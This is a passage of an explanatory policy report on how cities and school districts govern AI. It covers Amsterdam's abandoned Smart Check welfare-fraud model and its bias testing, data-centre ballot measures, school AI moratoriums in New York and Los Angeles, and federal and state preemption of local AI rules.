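The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it considered needless investigations a burden that each group should share equally.

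A model usually cannot satisfy all these measures at once if the groups differ in how many applications really need investigation. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 applicants, with 20 serious errors in one group and 10 in the other. A model that finds half the errors and wrongly flags five people in each group is fair by Amsterdam's measure. But a third of the flags in the first group are wrong (5 of 15), compared with half in the second (5 of 10). Someone has to decide which inequality matters more, because that cannot be determined by a bias test.

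By the city's own measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. After retraining, the gap almost vanished, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

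The correction covered only nationality. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in writing that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of groups such as migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

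The team also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. Sources disagree on the pilot's design and on which months it ran, though all place it between April and September. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no simultaneous human results for comparison.

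The journalists found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low for a population in which far fewer applications needed investigation than in the training data. Raising it could have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

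openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, gives a kinder account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. It publishes no figures for the first claim, so the journalists' version is better supported. The second claim is compatible with theirs. Suppose 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. A pilot of this size could reveal a worrying difference without establishing that the model had caused it.

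Smart Check's project manager wanted about another year of testing. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that Smart Check had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Was it a success of local governance?

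Amsterdam's project succeeded in one uncommon respect, because officials decided in advance what would count as failure, tested for it and stopped when they could not rule it out. The Dutch tax office and Australia's Human Services department both carried on for years after receiving warnings. Amsterdam also gave the journalists documents and code as soon as they asked, and ran tests for them on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

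The city's democratic bodies had much less to do with it. The recipients' council had advised the city to stop 20 months before it did. Elected councillors learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked. By then the city had spent years on the project, and discussion had moved from whether to profile applicants at all to bias scores.

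Stopping did not make welfare checks fair either, because the city returned to the caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. It promised a report on human bias, but as of June 2025 had postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". An unfair human process is no reason to adopt a model that does no better, but a city that finds bias in its staff's decisions should also address it.

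The Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, is a poor guide to what happened. It was last updated in September 2025 and marks the system as out of use, but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff. It omits the pilot's results, so a resident who relied on it would not learn why the city abandoned the system.

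### New York's task force without systems to study

A 2017 New York City Council bill would have made agencies publish the source code of systems that make decisions about people, and let members of the public test the systems with their own data. The law that took effect in 2018 instead created a task force of officials, academics and advocates to recommend rules.

The task force had no power to make agencies hand over information. Members complained publicly in 2019 that officials had not given them details of the systems they were supposed to assess. Without examples, they struggled to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. A broad definition might include spreadsheets, while a narrow one might omit a simple formula that decides who gets housing. The final report, published in November 2019, made general recommendations about managing such systems and informing the public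 but did not evaluate any particular system.

Agencies had reasons to be cautious about sharing information, including security and contracts that protected vendors' secrets, but an inquiry can address these by letting its members read material in confidence. Journalists with no official role learned far more about Smart Check, a single Amsterdam model, than New York's appointed experts learned about all of their city's models. New York responded to this gap with a 2022 law that requires agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use.

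### Buying a system without buying the answers

Amsterdam could reweight Smart Check and disclose several versions of it because its own staff had built it. Cities buy much more software than they build, and a city that buys a model may have no right to reweight or disclose it. For most systems, then, a city's power comes mainly from the contract and is greatest just before it signs.

A contractor developed Avola, and the city sends incident reports to that company. Civil society participants in the study by de Troya and colleagues could not tell whether these reports described wrongly assessed people or only technical faults. They also could not tell which body the contractor answered to. Errors will go uncounted unless the city counts them or the contract requires the company to do so.

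The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José convened in 2023, tries to strengthen buyers' bargaining position by giving them common documents. Its AI FactSheet is a form on which a vendor describes a system's purpose, training data and performance. Its template vendor agreement contains terms that an agency can add to its contract. A vendor might give up a sale rather than meet such demands from one small city, but it has more reason to comply if hundreds of customers ask for the same form.

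A fact sheet has the same weakness as a register entry, because the party that fills it in has the most to gain from a good impression. It also usually describes how the product performed somewhere else. Smart Check passed its tests on earlier applications from the same city and still failed on new ones, so a vendor's results from another city are weak evidence. A buyer that wanted to repeat Amsterdam's exercise would need contractual rights to test the product on local cases, compare error rates between groups, publish the results and end the contract without penalty if they were bad. It would also need notice of updates, because a new version can invalidate the old tests.

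Using those rights costs money. Amsterdam had an analytics team. A town with two IT staff could have an excellent contract and still never test the system. Sharing test results between agencies would help, as long as each agency still checked the system on some of its own cases.

### Internal rules and review boards

A city can also set rules for its own staff. Seattle's 2023 policy on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, required employees to obtain tools through the city's approval process and to review their output. A 2024 San Francisco ordinance requires a public inventory of the AI that city departments use. Managers can usually rewrite a policy without a council vote, so an ordinance is harder to drop quietly.

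Utrecht has its own impact assessment for checking algorithms against ethical standards as well as the law. Groningen set up an ethics committee on data and technology, and Bits of Freedom reports that the city considers the committee's advice when deciding whether to adopt a system. A committee can ask whether the city should use a system at all, which a data security form doesn't cover. But neither city could produce the relevant documents within the legal deadline. Residents can't judge whether a committee has any influence unless they can see what it advised and what the city then did.

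### Informing, consulting and deciding

Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, proposed a way to judge such arrangements in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much power residents have over the outcome. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to manage people's opinions. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents may learn about a plan, comment on it or sit on an advisory body, but officials can still ignore them. On the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, residents can negotiate with officials or make the decision.

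On the ladder of participation, a register counts as informing. Helsinki's also invites comments, according to the City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register*. This brings it closer to consultation, which is where Amsterdam's survey belongs.

The recipients' council belongs on the placation rung, although the word suggests bad faith. It had a formal role and several meetings, and its advice demonstrably changed the model, but it could not stop the pilot. As openresearch.amsterdam notes, citizen participation played a crucial part in the project's development, and the city council's eventual concerns reflected those of the recipients. But the alderman acted on the pilot's results, and nothing in the record suggests that the recipients' advice of March 2022 would have ended the project if those results had been good.

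In January 2024, two months after the Smart Check pilot ended, the city council abolished the recipients' council. The official decision, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and the city promised a new one. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the abolition was connected to the pilot. Still, an advisory body has little protection when its advice is unwelcome if the city council can dissolve it by a simple vote.

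San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board, whose advice on licence plate readers the council rejected in 2025, is on the same rung.

A citizens' jury is a small group of residents, usually chosen to reflect the wider population, who hear evidence and agree on recommendations. In 2021, the London borough of Camden used a similar residents' panel to develop principles for how it handles data, then adopted a data charter based on them. This gave the residents more influence over the council's rules than most consultations do. The charter's adoption does not show that Camden has since refused or altered any particular system, and the council kept the final say.

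Amsterdam's survey suggests that many people want more than this. Sixty-four percent of respondents wanted a say in whether the city uses an algorithm, and 90 percent wanted to be able to contest a decision made with one. But 40 percent felt not at all able to give their views, and some thought elected councillors should make the choice. A right of appeal may not satisfy the people most affected. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which the prospect of an appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions and did not overcome their basic rejection of them.

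Giving recipients a veto would have moved Amsterdam to the top rungs, but it would also have let one group block a system that might have spared some of its members a needless investigation. A milder rule would have required the elected council to vote on the recipients' objection in spring 2022, before the city had a working model to defend.

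## What say do communities have over data centres and AI in schools?

Amsterdam's benefit recipients could advise the city against an algorithm but could not stop it. American towns and school districts have stronger powers, though over other parts of AI. Towns control the land where companies want to build data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models and do much ordinary computing, while school districts control the software on pupils' devices. In autumn 2026, many towns and districts used these powers to refuse data centres or AI in schools.

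### Land, permits and taxes

The details vary by state, but a town or county usually has some of these powers over a proposed data centre:

- Zoning rules set out what owners may build in each area. A council can confine data centres to industrial land or leave them off the list everywhere.
- Where the zoning requires a special permit, a planning board hears each proposal and can attach conditions, such as a minimum distance from homes.
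- A moratorium stops new applications for a set period while officials write permanent rules.
- A council can offer a developer lower property taxes for some years, refuse to, or ask for something in return.
- Noise rules limit the sound that reaches the neighbours. A town that runs its own water supply can also cap how much a site takes.
- Voters can sometimes settle the question themselves, after a petition or because officials put it on the ballot.

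Timing matters, because a developer who already has permits or has started building can usually finish. A moratorium therefore works best before anyone applies.

### Forty-one votes

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose a ban or some other restriction everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven.

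These places are not a fair sample of the country, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where people are already angry about data centres. But opposition in Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres, extends beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

The total also combines very different questions. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the measures, includes bans, limits on power use, zoning for particular sites, agreements with developers, and rules that would require voters' approval in future. A "yes" vote restricts data centres in some of these measures and allows them in others. The tracker also includes advisory questions, which some Illinois communities put to voters. The results show officials what residents want but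 are not binding.

### What a 25-megawatt limit does

Voters in the Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury approved bans on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centres outright.

A data centre that drew Conneaut's limit of 25 megawatts all year would use 219,000 megawatt-hours, about as much electricity as 21,000 American homes. Companies building for AI often want hundreds of megawatts at one site, so the limit excludes those projects but allows a small data centre that serves a hospital or a bank. An outright ban like Piqua's could exclude the small one too, depending on how it defines a data centre.

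What a developer may build depends on how a power limit is defined as well as on the number. The limit can refer to a site's peak or average power use, and it can apply to each building or to the whole site. If it applied to each building, a company could put up five 20-megawatt buildings and use 100 megawatts in total. A town that wants to prevent this has to state in the measure that the limit covers the whole site.

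Ohio's constitution lets city voters make laws only on matters their city could legislate on, so Conneaut's ban applies only to land inside the city. It does not affect how anyone in Conneaut uses AI. A local employer can still screen job applicants with a model that runs in Virginia, and the police could still search a licence plate database on a distant server. But the ban would stop a large data centre even if it had nothing to do with AI.

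### Costs near and far

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about energy bills and land use, and Trapnell adds concerns about water and noise. The arguments in favour are jobs, investment and property tax revenue. Some of these effects are limited to the immediate neighbourhood while others spread across a region, so a local vote can control only some of them.

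Noise is the most local effect of a data centre. Outdoors, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so cooling fans and generators mostly disturb the nearest homes. A town can deal with this through its own noise limits, without banning data centres.

A data centre's water use depends on its cooling design. If the 25-megawatt site evaporated 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a commonly used industry average, it would need about 1.1 million litres a day, roughly what 950 American homes use. That could be a serious burden in a dry area, where neighbouring towns may rely on the same river or aquifer. Where water is plentiful, the site's electricity demand, equal to that of 21,000 homes, is probably the bigger concern. Cooling systems that recirculate their water need much less of it but often use more electricity.

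Electricity costs spread further than a data centre's other local effects. If a power company spends $200 million on lines and substations for data centres and recovers the money from 500,000 households, each household pays $400 over time. State regulators can make the data centres pay instead, and a large customer that pays more than it costs to serve can lower other people's bills. A town council usually makes none of these decisions. If Conneaut's vote moved a project to another town with the same power company, Conneaut's residents could still pay as much towards the new lines but get none of the tax revenue.

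That revenue depends on the deal. In an invented example, a data centre worth $500 million would owe $5 million a year at a tax rate of 1 percent. A council that forgave three-quarters of this would collect $1.25 million. If the site employed 50 people after construction, the tax break would cost $75,000 per job a year. The $1.25 million is still better than nothing if the developer would otherwise have built elsewhere, but the council rarely knows whether that threat is real.

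*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes the November votes as a sign of anger over utility costs and pollution, and as part of a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. If each town decides alone, developers may move refused projects to places where residents are less organised or need the money more. It is too early to tell whether the votes will have that effect.

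### Two school districts turn off AI

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States both announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI. Mayor Zohran Mamdani and his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced New York's in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), and *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* (New York City Public Schools) sets out the policy. Los Angeles's restrictions emerged at a committee meeting, Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*.

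| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor and the chancellor | Senior administrators, without a vote of the elected board |
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from preschool to eighth grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What is off limits | Any software in which pupils use generative AI, plus companion chatbots in every grade | Generative AI on devices the district owns |
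| Exceptions and gaps | Assistive technology for disabled pupils, tools for English learners, limited use in high schools | No policy yet on pupils' own devices |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI | May use AI on district devices |
| What happens next | An advisory coalition reports in April 2027 | A committee advises the board by the end of the school year |

In New York, up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in trials of five products. One of them, Quill, gives pupils 15 minutes of close reading practice a week. All high school pupils must take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and what its risks are.

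New York also forbids staff to use AI for grading, monitoring behaviour, or decisions about pupils' placement, promotion and graduation. Teachers may not use AI to grade even if they check every grade. Most rules on human oversight are less strict, because they let a system recommend a decision as long as a person makes it.

Los Angeles previously let pupils aged 13 or over use approved tools after lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Its new rule leaves a large gap, because a pupil with a laptop at home can use any chatbot on it. The district can track AI use on a personal device only if the pupil has logged in with a school account. Pupils who depend on a school device are therefore more restricted than classmates whose families can afford their own.

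### Google links search to AI

Turning off a chatbot is easier than removing AI from other software. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that generative AI is "hard to disentangle" from other software. Some design, translation and read-aloud tools now use it, and Google puts an AI-written summary above its search results. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the summary, but its position makes it hard to avoid reading.

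New York City disabled Google's Gemini chatbot and the search engine's AI Mode on pupils' Chromebooks. It also asked Google to disable its AI summaries, but these were still appearing in early November, according to Gould (2026) in *NYC schools’ standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search*.

That week Google announced that schools that block AI will lose access to its search engine from early 2027. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that the decision puzzled education technology experts. Google said that search and AI are too closely integrated to separate. It also said that schools would have more choice, because Gemini, its notebook tool and search would all be off until a school turned them on. None of these three settings provides search without AI.

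Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into schools. Alex Bores, a state legislator, pointed out that DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, lets people opt out of AI, so Google could do the same for children. The city is in a weak position to insist on this because its schools have 1.3 million Chromebooks and teachers set work through Google Classroom. Naveed Hasan, who sits on the panel that votes on the city's education contracts, suggested that future contracts should stop companies from changing software that schools have already bought.

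Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for a total ban, argued in September that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features of their products. So far the result is mixed. Google said it was responding to schools' concerns by redesigning its search AI to guide pupils through problems step by step, but it kept the AI.

### Who is local in a district of 900,000?

New York's figures imply that its school district has about 900,000 pupils, more than most states have in all their public schools. A single rule for the whole district is local only compared with a state or federal rule.

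The city first proposed leaving most decisions to teachers. In March 2026 Samuels published draft guidance that rated almost all pupil use yellow on a traffic-light scale, leaving teachers to judge when it was appropriate. Parents protested, and thousands signed petitions for a moratorium. Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*) and told principals to pause software purchases until new rules were ready (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*).

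So the parents who organised did not want the decision made as close to the classroom as possible. That is understandable, because parents do not control a teacher's choice any more than the mayor's, and it is easier to campaign against one citywide policy than to argue with each of a child's teachers. But the petitioners do not speak for every family. A parent who wants a seventh-grader to practise maths with an AI tutor at school now cannot choose this unless an exception applies. Middle schools, unlike high schools, cannot apply to join a trial.

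Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor interviewed by Klein, sees good reasons to turn off the worst tools but prefers school-level or community-level policies, because families in a big district hold very different views. The district could handle privacy checks and contracts, since it has more bargaining power than any single school, and each school could choose among the tools that pass. Some parents would still be outvoted at their school.

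New York says it shares decisions with families through school leadership teams, community councils and the panel that votes on contracts. It also consulted the public in spring 2026. The campaign changed the policy, but parents had no vote on the moratorium.

In Los Angeles, even the elected school board had no vote on the AI moratorium. The board had voted unanimously in June to limit screen time, and administrators treated the moratorium as a way of carrying out that decision. Board members learned of it at the committee meeting. Two of them, Kelly Gonez and Nick Melvoin, did not object to the policy, but Melvoin was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board". Limiting children's laptop hours is a different decision from banning one kind of software for 17-year-olds, and the board could have voted on the ban too.

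### What the studies of learning support

Both sides can cite good experiments. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford drew on a repository of 1,686 papers and found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Of these, 42 examined tools that students use, and just five of the 42 took place in American schools. Most of the rest involved university students or took place in other countries.

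How students use AI seems to matter a great deal. In one trial, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher when tested straight afterwards and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked AI to explain things than among those who had it draft their essays, but this evidence is weaker because the students chose how to use AI.

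Evidence is mixed on whether schools should buy AI tutors that give hints and withhold answers. Turkish high school pupils who practised with such a tutor did better in a later exam than those who used an ordinary chatbot. But in a study of 199 American college students, those who immediately received the answer and an explanation outperformed those who got hints first. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) also reports that one AI tutor may have helped struggling middle school pupils in maths, while another harmed college students' engagement and grades.

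David Deming, a Harvard economist, is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026), he counts 49 broadly positive results among 75 studies, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. One of his favourites is a trial in Sierra Leone, where pupils who used Google's guided tutor made large gains in maths. Google took part in that research. The tutor supplemented teaching, with teachers setting the objectives and pupils working in pairs.

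A count like this gives equal weight to studies of 22 and 770 people, both of which appear in the Stanford review. Deming also argues that researchers are not hiding bad results, because 9 of the 14 studies that had registered their plans in advance were positive, almost the same share as in the whole set. With only 14 studies, though, the true share could plausibly be from about 35 to 87 percent. The 14 would also not include any registered study whose results were never released.

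Deming has a stronger case against bans that nobody can enforce. In a Brown University course that banned AI, students averaged 96 percent on a take-home exam and 49 percent on a supervised final. The exams were different, but a gap that large suggests widespread cheating, which penalised the honest students. Schools can enforce a ban much better in a supervised classroom than on homework.

Both American districts still let teachers use AI to prepare lessons, and neither moratorium addresses the possible effect on pupils. In a single study in Türkiye, giving secondary teachers an AI tool reduced their pupils' motivation, although nobody had told the pupils about the tool. The teachers mostly used it to produce materials, which they barely revised.

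None of this shows that a moratorium improves learning, and New York's will provide little evidence of its effect on younger pupils because it covers all of them at once. The high school trials could be more informative, but schools apply to join them, and those that volunteer may have keener teachers. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the schools selected with those that weren't. The advisory coalition will report in April 2027, before the trials have run for a full school year.

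### Buildings and classrooms compared

Ohio's voters answered a specific question about data centres, while New York's voters elected a mayor who also runs the police, housing and much else, so his moratorium has a less direct mandate. But the Ohio votes excluded people with a stake in the result, including neighbours outside the city limits who share the city's grid or water. The New York policy mostly affects the city's own pupils, who cannot vote, though most have parents who can. It may also have some effect elsewhere, since other districts often watch the largest ones and companies design products with them in mind.

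Local councils and school districts both lack some of the expertise they need. A small-town council may have to judge a developer's forecasts of noise and water use without an engineer of its own, though it can often make the applicant pay for an independent review. School districts employ thousands of people who understand teaching but few who can test software. New York City's mayor promised an exhaustive review of every tool, including evidence that it helps pupils learn. According to New York City Public Schools, the existing process covers only data privacy and security, and the city has yet to build the capacity to check for bias and educational value.

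Approval of a data centre is harder for a town to undo than a ban, because the building may stand for decades. A town can repeal a ban, although by then the developer may have built somewhere else. This is a reason for an unsure town to begin with a moratorium. School rules are easier to reverse. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, and by May their chancellor at the time, David Banks, wanted to embrace it. The earlier decision to put more than a million Google laptops in the city's schools was harder to reverse, though few people would have considered it a decision about AI.

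## Who can overrule a local decision about AI?

Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government displaces a local rule, such as Conneaut's limit on data centres. Congress can preempt state and city laws, and a state can preempt its cities' laws.

Sometimes a legislature preempts local rules expressly, by stating in a statute that cities may not regulate something. Courts can also infer preemption if a statute covers a subject so fully that it leaves no room for local rules, or if a local rule conflicts with the statute.

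A central rule can set a floor on how strict local rules must be, a ceiling on how strict they may be, or both. Suppose a state orders police to delete licence plate readings within 60 days. If the rule is only a floor, a city may require deletion within 30 days, as San Diego did, but may not allow 90. If it is also a ceiling, the city may not set a shorter limit either, so the same 60-day limit applies to every police force in the state.

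Preemption mostly limits a city's power to regulate private companies. A city also buys products and employs people, and its decision not to buy a product is usually not a law that could be preempted.

### Cities have the powers their states give them

The US Constitution does not mention cities. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that let Pittsburgh absorb its smaller neighbour, Allegheny City. The law counted both cities' votes together, so Pittsburgh's voters could approve the merger even if most voters in Allegheny City opposed it. The court held that a state may enlarge, shrink or abolish its cities as it sees fit.

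States use two main approaches to local power, according to a report by Bauer, Funk and colleagues for the National League of Cities. Under Dillon's Rule, a city often cannot act without the state's express permission. Under home rule, the state delegates power over certain local affairs in advance, and courts frequently have to decide how far that power extends. A city with home rule can therefore pass an ordinance without first finding a state law that allows it, though the ordinance may be challenged later.

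Bauer and colleagues found that, as of September 2023, 51 percent of states limited local authority over at least one of three technologies: AI, face recognition and delivery robots. Thirty-seven percent expanded it for at least one. Few of the limits concerned AI in general, since only six states had AI laws that affected local government. Four of those six, including Texas, gave cities more authority or money to use AI.

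Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, overrides local ordinances, resolutions and rules on the use of AI systems. Read literally, the Act could override an ordinance about a city's own software as well as one about private companies.

San Francisco's power over AI has depended on whose technology it wants to control. The city could ban its own police from using face recognition in 2019. But in August 2023 a state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise run paid driverless taxis across the city at all hours. City officials had objected, partly because the cars had got in the way of firefighters.

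States have also overruled local decisions on data centres. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state has certified. A ban like Conneaut's could not stop such a project. In Michigan, the Saline Township board voted in September 2025 against rezoning farmland for a data centre of more than a gigawatt. The developer and the landowners sued under state law, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled within weeks and let the project proceed.

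State rules can also restrain cities that want more surveillance. California law forbids local police from sharing licence plate data with agencies in other states, and in October 2025 the state's attorney general sued El Cajon, a neighbour of San Diego, for allegedly doing so. The law sets only a minimum level of protection, so San Diego was still free to abandon its licence plate readers altogether.

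### A failed moratorium and an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI, including automated decision systems. The bill would have suspended local AI rules for private employers and might have suspended parts of surveillance ordinances. A city could still have declined to sign a contract for an AI system.

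Senator Ted Cruz tried to get a version of the moratorium on state and local AI laws through the Senate, but senators voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposed the plan. House Republican leaders considered reviving preemption in November through the annual defence bill. In a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), members of Congress objected to any moratorium on states and local governments enforcing their own AI laws. The bill passed without a moratorium.

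President Trump wanted "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department had to list the laws it considered a problem (Associated Press, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026).

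An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law or a city ordinance. The task force has to persuade a court that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only where Congress has given them that power, so states can also challenge the loss of broadband money. Still, the threat of losing money can influence a state without a court ruling, and it may give the state a reason to restrain its cities.

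The order has little effect on what governments buy. It asked presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, but told them not to propose preempting rules on how state governments buy and use AI. It also exempted state rules on child safety and on data centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits.

### Colorado changes its law before a court rules

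Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI could have tested these arguments. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the Justice Department both challenged it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. But ABC News reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it would go to court against any state's AI law. Both reports could be accurate if the department had joined xAI's case instead of starting its own.

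On 14 May 2026, before any court ruling, Colorado's governor signed the narrower law that replaced the original, so the legal question remained unanswered. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure to replace the original law, but Colorado had already postponed it once, and many local businesses were among the law's critics.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind courts. If a court accepted the FTC's theory, it would affect companies' duties, but a city could still choose its own software.

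### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Members of Congress kept trying to write a statute. In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override at least some state AI laws, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

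The June draft would have stopped any state or political subdivision from "specifically regulating the development of any AI model" for three years. It would have exempted general laws, as well as rules on activities at or after deployment. The law firm McGuireWoods concluded in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that most state obligations on companies that use AI, including those under employment and privacy law, would remain.

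A city could therefore have kept a rule that employers must audit their hiring software, but it could not have ordered software companies to train their models on different data. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A city that wanted such a summary could still have asked for it in a contract.

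Trahan's office preferred to say that the draft would "federalize" California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced AI models, although Roll Call noted that the text did not distinguish this from preemption. The word made some sense, because the draft would have imposed similar duties nationally and let state attorneys general help enforce them. But states could not have strengthened those duties during the three years.

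In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states and political subdivisions from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for independent auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill preserves general laws, laws that protect minors, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and "State procurement and use rules". That last phrase does not mention cities, but a city that chooses which software its own staff use imposes no obligation on a developer.

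City councils would lose little under this bill. They seldom regulate the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, and California's law on advanced models already prevents the state's cities from adding rules on catastrophic risk.

The bill may change further. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stay in force and federal law would override weaker ones. This would satisfy one of the main objections to the earlier draft, but somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require two audits a year by a firm the developer chooses, while federal law required one by a government-licensed auditor. The state's audits would be more frequent but possibly less independent.

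Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in mid-September that they had not published the text, so the bill's effect on cities was unknown.

### The position in early December 2026

Congress has not passed a general law to preempt state or local AI rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House by 17 September, but none had reached the floor. Democrats take control of the House in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

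| Measure | Position | Effect on local rules for private companies | Effect on what a city itself buys or uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Rejected by the Senate | Would have suspended most AI rules | Could refuse a contract, but some ordinances might have been at risk |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Cannot displace them, but supports lawsuits and pressure on funding | Almost none |
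| FTC policy statement | Proposed in July | Would support claims that some rules conflict with federal law | None apparent |
| June draft | Its sponsors moved on to a narrower bill | Would have barred rules on model development for three years | None on ordinary purchases |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed, with changes under discussion | Would bar new duties on developers in three areas | None on ordinary purchases |
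| Senate negotiations | No text by mid-September | Unknown | Unknown |

A city that wants to refuse an AI system currently has more reason to worry about its state legislature than about Congress.

### The arguments for and against one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". They describe the state laws as serious work but want a lasting framework. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, adds that developers need clear rules and that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trump puts more weight on the race with China, which he thinks makes differing state rules too great a risk.

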